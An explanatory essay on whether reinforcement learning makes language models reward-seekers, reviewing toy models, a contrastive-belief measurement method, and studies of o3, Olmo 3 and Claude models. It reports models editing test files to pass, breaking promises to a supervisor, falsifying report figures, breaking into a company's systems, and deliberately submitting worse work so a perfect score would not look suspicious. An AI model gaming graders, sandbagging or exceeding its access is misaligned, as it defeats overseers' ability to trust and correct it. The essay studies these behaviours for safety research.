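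Variety could also favor honesty. OpenAI's study found the kind of transfer assumed in the toy model, but for beneficial traits that developers want. A habit of finding out what is true and reporting it can help with almost any task, and so can a habit of finding out what the grader rewards. Where graders are usually right, the variety of tasks gives no clear reason to expect training to favor one habit over the other.

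Training on varied tasks may not produce a single general habit. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* distinguishes three possible results of training a model on different objectives in turn: a generalist strategy that serves many objectives, a conditional policy that does different things in different settings, and a strategy that keeps changing as the objectives change. Which one develops depends on how easily the model can tell the settings apart and how strongly it is pushed to use the same internal machinery for all of them. The inoculated models described earlier had learned conditional policies.

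In the toy model, easily distinguished tasks would have a low c. If c were 0.01 instead of 0.5, the number of tasks needed would rise from about 50 to about 2,500. Training on many tasks therefore doesn't necessarily encourage general habits. A thousand programming problems with similar tests might encourage reasoning about tests more than a thousand tasks with nothing in common would.

Reasoning about reward need not lead to bad behavior, and the author told a commenter that the toy model was not meant to separate good outcomes from bad ones. The toy model is about whether thinking about graders spreads, so it is relevant to the objection but gives little evidence about how much harm would follow.

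### Variety with a fixed amount of training

The discussion so far has assumed that each new task adds training. But developers usually have limited computing power, so adding tasks leaves fewer attempts at each one. This strengthens the case for a general habit, because a skill that doesn't transfer between tasks gets less practice, while training on every task still develops the general habit.

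Take the same example again, with starting success rates of 80% and 20%, a starting share of 1% and c equal to 0.5 for the tendency alone. Suppose the developers can afford 400 units of training, where a unit is one step of the equations on one task:

| Number of tasks | Units per task | Final success rate of local skill | Final share of attempts that reason about reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | over 99% | under 1% |
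| 50 | 8 | about 59% | about 7% |
| 400 | 1 | about 23% | about 86% |

With one task, the model learns the local skill almost perfectly, so reasoning about reward adds little. With 400 tasks, it has barely begun to learn any of the local skills, and reasoning about reward keeps its advantage. Large language models train on many tasks, so they may be closer to the last row than the first. But they also start with general skills from pretraining, which would raise the 20% starting figure and shrink the gap.

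*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) addresses the same issue with a formal framework called *Trait Selection Decomposition*. Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research developed the framework to find out which training pressures make some traits more common during reinforcement learning. It quantifies those pressures so that researchers can compare and test claims they have mostly argued about in words. If developers knew which pressure was spreading a harmful trait, they could change that pressure instead of trying to suppress the trait afterward.

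The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking. This agrees with the toy model and the table above. The researchers also verified the decomposition in experiments on several reinforcement learning setups and models. That is a significant advance on *Physics of RL*, whose author had not yet tested its equations on a language model. But a correct account of the pressures on a trait does not by itself establish how strong those pressures are when a particular model is trained. The Price equation that Soubki and colleagues used has a similar limit.

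The prediction about variety also applies to any other strategy that works across environments. It is much better support for the claim that broad habits gain from varied training than for the claim that reasoning about graders gains most. To predict whether training would favor reasoning about graders over, for example, a general habit of careful honesty, researchers would need to know how often a model uses each at the start of training, how well each works and how far each transfers.

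*Physics of RL* proposes experiments that could supply these numbers. Researchers would choose or build tasks on which reasoning about reward gives a known advantage, then finetune a model to reason about reward often enough for a small training run to detect. First they would train on each task alone, to check whether a larger advantage makes the reasoning spread faster and to measure how much of it carries over to the other tasks. Then they would train on larger and larger sets of tasks. If the toy model is right, the trained model should need less of the initial finetuning as the number of tasks grows. The author thinks these experiments would be more informative than analyzing existing training runs, where examining each assumption separately would be hopelessly difficult.

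Comparisons between finished models have the same difficulty. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found that OpenAI's o3 sided more with its grader as reinforcement learning went on. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, looked for the same effect in Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find it. Task variety could explain the difference, but the models also differ in size, pretraining data and how much reinforcement learning they had.

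## Measurements of grader-following in trained models

A reward-seeker gives the same answers as a well-intentioned model wherever the grader is right, so ordinary tests cannot distinguish them, and either could score high on a test of honesty. In CoinRun, researchers could separate two goals by moving the coin in a few levels. Højmark and colleagues point out that this approach may fail for reward-seeking, because a model that predicts its grader correctly will score well on any new inputs developers add.

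A model's written reasoning gives incomplete evidence of whether it is following a grader. Højmark and colleagues gave two checkpoints of o3 (versions saved partway through training) tests that tempted them to follow a grader. The checkpoints reasoned about graders in 30% to 32% of samples but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%, so in some samples they must have acted without writing about it. Højmark and colleagues also describe a test in which a user asked for a random odd number while a stray block of data mentioned a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

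Telling a model in the prompt what its grader prefers is not a reliable way to measure grader-following either, because the model may suspect a test. One model sided with users because it thought graders would reward that. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also took the conflict between user and grader preferences for a test, and wrote its program in the style that users preferred. Højmark and colleagues picked these examples by hand, but the examples illustrate how a model can appear to ignore its grader's stated preference while still trying to satisfy the grader.

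### Opposite beliefs in two copies of a model

Højmark and colleagues take a model already trained with reinforcement learning, change its beliefs through synthetic document finetuning, and then give it tasks whose prompts do not mention the new beliefs. They measure reward-seeking by how much the model's behavior changes when its beliefs about the grader change.

Most of the tests concern programming style. A program can build a list with a compact expression called a *comprehension* or with an explicit loop. It can use single or double quotation marks, and it can handle errors or stop when one occurs. None of these choices is correct in general, so a model has little reason to prefer one except habit or the chance of pleasing someone.

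The documents attribute opposite preferences to two *authorities*. One is usually an OpenAI grader that scores code during training. The other may be the people who use AI to write programs, OpenAI's leadership, or a fictional European Union law that the researchers expected to matter little. For each authority and preference, a language model wrote about 4,600 documents, including news articles, internal memos and academic papers. These documents describe only what each authority prefers, never how an AI model behaves, so a model cannot learn the behavior just by imitating them. Anthropic's earlier documents about reward hacking, by contrast, also described Claude's character.

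Two copies of the same model receive opposite beliefs. One copy learns that the grader, G, prefers a feature f, such as comprehensions, while the other authority, D, prefers its opposite, ¬f. The second copy learns the reverse. If R is how often a copy's programs have feature f, the gap is

gap = R(G prefers f, D prefers ¬f) − R(G prefers ¬f, D prefers f)

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 70% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favor. A habit of using comprehensions does not create a gap by itself, because both copies have it.

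Percentage points can hide a strong effect when a feature is very rare or very common, so Højmark and colleagues also calculate the gap in log-odds, ln[R/(1 − R)]. A change from 30% to 70% is 40 points and a change from 1% to 5% is 4, but the two are almost equal in log-odds, at about 1.69 and 1.65.

### Why the documents include a second authority

Højmark and colleagues first tried changing models' beliefs about one authority at a time. This failed because models infer one authority's wishes from another's. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and started using comprehensions. A model that wanted only to help its users could assume that those users like whatever the grader rewards.

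A simple calculation shows how opposing preferences help. Suppose the log-odds of using comprehensions are

log-odds = b + w_G × g + w_D × d

where b is the model's habit, and g and d are +1 if it believes that the grader or the other authority prefers comprehensions and −1 if it believes the opposite. The weights w_G and w_D measure how much the model cares about each. Now let a fraction t of what the model learns about one authority carry over to its beliefs about the other. If the documents mention only the grader, the difference between the two copies is

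2 × (w_G + t × w_D)

With opposing preferences, it becomes

2 × (1 − t) × (w_G − w_D)

A model that cares only about its users has w_G = 0 and w_D = 1. If t is 0.5, documents about the grader alone produce a difference of +1, which makes the model look like a reward-seeker. Documents that give the grader and the users opposing preferences produce a difference of −1, which correctly shows that the model favors the users. In this second case, the carried-over beliefs shrink the difference but cannot reverse its sign as long as t is below 1.

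The calculation gives a gap of zero whether the model ignores both authorities or gives them equal weight. Because the method compares the influence of two authorities, it does not measure how much the grader influences a model in absolute terms. It also cannot rule out that something outside the comparison, such as OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, has more influence than either.

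### Checking the method on models with known aims

Højmark and colleagues built three models that each tried to please a known authority, because nobody knows in advance whom an ordinary model tries to please. They started with gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model, and told it to act for the grader, for users or for OpenAI's leadership in a workspace where their preferences conflicted. They kept the attempts that ended with the right choice for that authority and had the model rewrite its reasoning as if pleasing that authority were its own aim. They then finetuned a separate copy of the model on each authority's set of rewritten attempts.

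On short Python problems, each model favored the authority it had learned to please over every other. When the documents set the grader against users, the grader-pleasing model had a gap of 81 points on comprehensions. The results were similar on three other sets of coding tasks, except that the user-pleasing model leaned slightly toward the grader on all three.

Højmark and colleagues attribute this mostly to the model rather than the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned toward the grader, and the training to please users had a weaker effect than the other two. Compared with the original, the user-pleasing model did move toward users. This explanation is plausible, but it suggests that the method is better at detecting a change in a model than at determining whom the model obeys. Comparing versions of one model also helps when the documents about one authority are more believable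 than those about another. That difference can bias a single gap, but it cannot easily explain why the gap grows when the same documents are used on a later version.

Two models from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, provided a more independent check. Redwood had trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on programming tasks with automatic tests. Both models learned to pass by editing the test files. Højmark and colleagues then measured the average gap on comprehensions across the three pairings that included the grader:

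| Model | Before reward-hacking training | After |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The documents did not mention editing tests. A model that had learned only to edit test files should be no more likely than before to write comprehensions because a grader favors them. In gpt-oss-120b, rewarding one exploit therefore seems to have strengthened a much broader tendency to act on beliefs about graders. In the terms introduced earlier, this looks like flexible reward-pursuit rather than a reward-instilled reflex such as a habit of editing tests.

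Both models learned the same kind of hack, but one followed the grader's preferences far more than the other on tasks unrelated to the hack. Redwood had independently formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b took to reward-seeking faster and reasoned about it more openly. The difference between the models counts against the objection's fourth assumption, that the reward earned in training determines how a model behaves later. However, the models had different pretraining, so the comparison does not show what caused the difference.

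### o3 during reinforcement learning

Redwood's models trained on tasks that rewarded hacking. To see what more ordinary training does, Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints of o3 from a reinforcement learning run meant to improve its capabilities, with no safety training. They finetuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering every pair of authorities, all three style features and both directions of belief, and measured the style of the programs each copy wrote on 14 sets of coding tasks.

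Ten of the 14 sets involved a moral choice, such as whether to disable a system that monitors the model. The researchers included these sets because ambiguous situations seem to make models think more about what is being graded, but they still scored only the style of the code.

The average gap in the grader's favor grew from the early to the late checkpoints against all three other authorities. The gaps between pairs of those other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, stayed about the same or changed much less. Reinforcement learning therefore did not simply make the model more responsive to authority in general.

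The contrast does not rule out every other explanation. If later checkpoints absorbed documents better, both weights in the calculation above would grow by the same factor. This would widen the gap wherever the grader already had more influence, but leave it near zero between two authorities with equal influence. Højmark and colleagues considered this explanation, longer reasoning, and several others, and found that none adequately explained the rise.

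The effect was clear on short Python problems and on a promise-keeping test. It was smaller on ethical dilemmas and more realistic programming exercises, where it was uncertain or slightly negative against some authorities. The models may have given the grader less weight on these tasks, or they may have recalled the documents less often. In general, Højmark and colleagues found that a model could answer direct questions about its new beliefs and still fail to use them in a complicated task.

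### Broken promises

A preference for one kind of quotation mark is harmless, so Højmark and colleagues also tested whether beliefs about the grader could affect honesty. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded completing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The copies then faced a programming task that they needed a certain file-editing tool to finish, but they had to promise a supervisor not to use it.

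| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded task completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In log-odds, the gap grew from about 0.75 to about 4.2. The late checkpoint's 9% is especially informative because that copy kept its promise, as the grader preferred, even though it believed OpenAI's leadership wanted it to finish the task.

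Before finetuning, the early checkpoint broke its promise much more often than either of its finetuned copies did. The late checkpoint originally broke its promise about as often as its copy that believed the grader rewarded task completion, so the documents did not make the late checkpoint more dishonest. The large change was in the copy that learned that the grader rewarded honesty.

Both sets of documents lowered the early checkpoint's rate, and Højmark and colleagues suspect this is because both made honesty more prominent in the model's thinking. The late checkpoint's original behavior could mean that the model already assumed its grader cared only about finished tasks. It could also have come from a simple habit of finishing tasks that lasted at least until the model learned something new about its grader.

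In its written reasoning, one copy of the late checkpoint recalled a document in which the leadership treated any broken promise as a failure, then considered whether the grader would accept an honest report that the task was impossible. It concluded that the grader would run the tests and mark such a report as a failure. It made the promise and then used the tool. Højmark and colleagues chose this example because it was unusually clear, so it shows that a decision can happen this way but not how often.

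The same copies took a second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified figures in a regulatory report. Again, opposite beliefs about the grader made little difference to the early checkpoint but a large difference to the late one.

These results suggest that a trained model's knowledge of its grader affects its behavior. Changing beliefs about the grader affected the late checkpoint more than the early one, which should not have happened if the late checkpoint had only learned habits that happened to earn reward. But the evidence comes from a single training run, and mostly from short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues also did not broadly check whether finetuning on the documents had changed the models in ways unrelated to the beliefs.

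One commenter on the forum post by Højmark and colleagues wondered whether the method works only because developers do not yet use it in training. If developers did, models might learn to distrust the documents. The researchers similarly worry that more capable models might recognize that someone had changed their beliefs and hide their real preferences.

### The attempt to repeat the result on Olmo 3

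Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, argues that models now fairly consistently become reward-seekers. Meinke, who supervised the o3 study, cites an incident in which models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Training had surely never rewarded that action, so Meinke concludes that the models worked out the approach in pursuit of a high score. The incident fits reward-seeking well, but a single case cannot establish how common the tendency is.

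A result published two days earlier points the other way. In December 2026, vigji tried to repeat the o3 study with Olmo 3, whose developers have released versions from before and after its reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks, but did not find the effect. vigji did the work during a course in AI safety research and published the code, documents and all the test outputs, so others can check whether the method or the model was responsible for the different result.

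The method could be responsible, because it needs careful adjustment. Højmark and colleagues revised their documents and training procedure many times before the results became reliable, and they warn that a null result on a new model could mean only that the procedure suited it poorly. The documents must also describe authorities that the model connects with its own situation. An OpenAI model has good reason to treat OpenAI's leadership as its developer, but Olmo and Kimi do not.

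vigji trained *adapters*, which are small sets of added parameters, whereas Højmark and colleagues updated all of o3's parameters. This technical difference is less likely to matter, because Højmark and colleagues also found large gaps when they used adapters on gpt-oss-120b.

The difference between the models may also be real. OpenAI trained o3 with a lot of reinforcement learning, and the checkpoints in the study had no safety training. Olmo 3 learned first from example answers, then from pairs of better and worse answers, and only then from automatic checks. Kimi K2.5's gap reached only 15 points even though its training directly rewarded hacking, so a much weaker effect in Olmo would be easy to miss.

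It is less likely that Olmo never thinks about being tested. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* tracked how often Olmo models wrote that they might be in a test. The rate was about 1% in pretraining. It rose when the models learned from example answers, fell sharply when they learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and rose again when they were trained on answers scored by automatic checks. In one version, about three more weeks of that last stage roughly doubled the rate.

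If vigji's result holds up, reinforcement learning can make a model write more about tests without making it side more with its grader. That would fit the distinction between thinking about a grader and acting on those thoughts. It would also mean that Meinke's generalization is too broad, at least for open models with comparatively little reinforcement learning.

### Grader awareness inside Claude models

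Researchers can also look for knowledge of graders in a network's internal activity. Anthropic's monitor detected grader awareness in 5% of sampled Claude Opus 4.8 training episodes. Even at that rate, if a model makes eight attempts at each task and signs of awareness appear independently in each attempt, about 34% of tasks will have at least one attempt with them. Training would then often compare attempts with and without grader awareness.

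The 5% figure does not show that the awareness affected anything, because a network can represent a fact without using it, as the objection allows. Early versions of Opus 4.8 also wrote about what a grader would probably check and adapted their answers to it, but written reasoning does not always match the cause of an answer.

Anthropic reports a more direct finding for a later model, Claude Fable 5, in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Højmark and colleagues summarize the card's results on graders. Anthropic used *linear probes*, simple classifiers that read information from a network's activity, and found that Fable 5 represented easily hacked environments differently from those that were hard to hack. This difference grew over training, as did reasoning about graders that the model did not write down.

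Anthropic then used *steering*, which changes a network's activity while it runs, to push Fable 5 away from its representation of the grader. The model's behavior changed and its training reward fell.

In the earlier model of the medical summarizer, steering is like setting g, the representation of what the rater has read, to 0. If the weight a on that representation were also 0, nothing would change. Fable 5's behavior and reward did change, so its knowledge of the grader was not inert. The representation must have influenced its outputs, and on average this influence helped it earn reward. Policy-gradient training tends to strengthen influences that increase reward.

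The lost reward could have come from agreement cases, disagreement cases or both. If thinking about the grader helped Fable 5 understand unclear tasks, removing the representation would lower its reward even with a perfect grader. This would contradict the objection's first assumption, that both policies succeed equally often in agreement cases. If the representation instead helped the model exploit the grader's mistakes, the drop in reward would show that the model was using its knowledge of the grader to collect reward that, according to the objection, comes from the mistakes alone.

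Steering is imperfect evidence. Pushing a network away from one representation can disturb others, and "what the grader wants" may overlap with "what the task requires." A drop in reward is therefore most convincing if similar pushes in unrelated directions cause a smaller drop. A more basic problem is that a model which has learned to rely on some information will do worse when it suddenly loses it, but a model that never had the information might have learned another way to earn the same reward. A defender of the objection could therefore accept the result and still say that training would have produced the same behavior without that information.

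Sometimes a model's reasoning about oversight leads it to submit worse work. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos describes a case in which the model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks." A model that only repeated whatever had scored highest would have had no reason to do this.

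Claude Mythos 5.2 shows more signs of evaluation awareness than earlier Anthropic models, although the figures come from audits, not training. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that internal readings linked the model's belief that it was being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes behavior. A model might become more honest in a test, more cautious, or just more likely to comment on the test, and developers would need to respond differently in each case.

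### Alignment training on models that know their graders

If a model behaves well because it recognizes a test, training on that test may not teach it to behave well elsewhere. In 2025, Bronson Schoen and colleagues trained models not to deceive their developers or pursue hidden aims. Højmark and colleagues report that this training generalized significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders. They see this as preliminary evidence that such training can change a model's beliefs about rewards without changing its preferences.

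The group-relative update is one way this could happen. Suppose developers reward models for keeping promises, and each model makes eight attempts at a scenario. One model doesn't recognize the test and breaks its promise in three attempts, so training makes those attempts less likely. A second model would break promises just as often in ordinary use, but it recognizes the test and keeps its promise all eight times. Every attempt gets the same score, so training doesn't change the model.

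In this example, the grader judges every attempt correctly. The two models differ only in whether they recognize the test, yet training improves only one of them. This is a serious problem for the objection because it arises even when a developer has removed all of the grader's mistakes. How serious it is in practice depends on how often models recognize such tests. Schoen and colleagues' result is consistent with this explanation but does not confirm it, since models that are more aware of their graders usually differ in other ways too, such as in capability.

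Højmark and colleagues consider it unsettled whether reward-seeking models are harder to align. This is the first question in *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a list they published after their paper. They think the case for expecting difficulty is strongest for a model that pleases its overseers now in order to achieve something else later. Their measurement cannot identify such models, because a model that uses approval to avoid being changed would side with the grader, as would one that values approval for its own sake.

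### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares the same training run with and without knowledge of the grader. The o3 study measures what changed between earlier and later versions of one run, and it adds the contrasting beliefs only after the training it examines. Anthropic removed a representation that Fable 5 had already learned to use. Schoen and colleagues' result links awareness to poorer generalization but does not show that awareness is the cause. The experiments described earlier that planted knowledge before reinforcement learning come closest, but most also gave the models hints about particular hacks or a favorable attitude toward hacking.

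A direct test would start with two versions of one pretrained model that differ only in what they know about graders. Both would train on the same tasks, with the same rewards and the same amount of computing power. Researchers would measure each version's gap before and after training, then calculate

effect of knowledge = (growth of the gap with knowledge) − (growth of the gap without it)

If the objection is right, the result should be close to zero. Suppose the gap grew from 10 to 60 points in the informed version and from 5 to 50 in the other. Knowledge would then account for only 5 of the 50 points of growth in the informed version. Repeating the experiment with few tasks and with many would also test the prediction that varied training favors reasoning about reward.

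The uninformed version could still work out a lot about its grader from the tasks and scores alone, just as o3 came to suspect that it was being tested for alignment without having trained on such tests. Removing what the model knows about graders could also remove useful knowledge about software testing, which would lower its reward for an unrelated reason.

The measurement could also be misleading, because the documents would tell both versions about graders at the end. A version that had never learned what a grader is might ignore the documents, and its gap would then be small because it didn't understand them. Researchers would therefore also have to compare the two versions without documents, checking how much reward each earned, which of the grader's mistakes it exploited and how it behaved when the grader changed.
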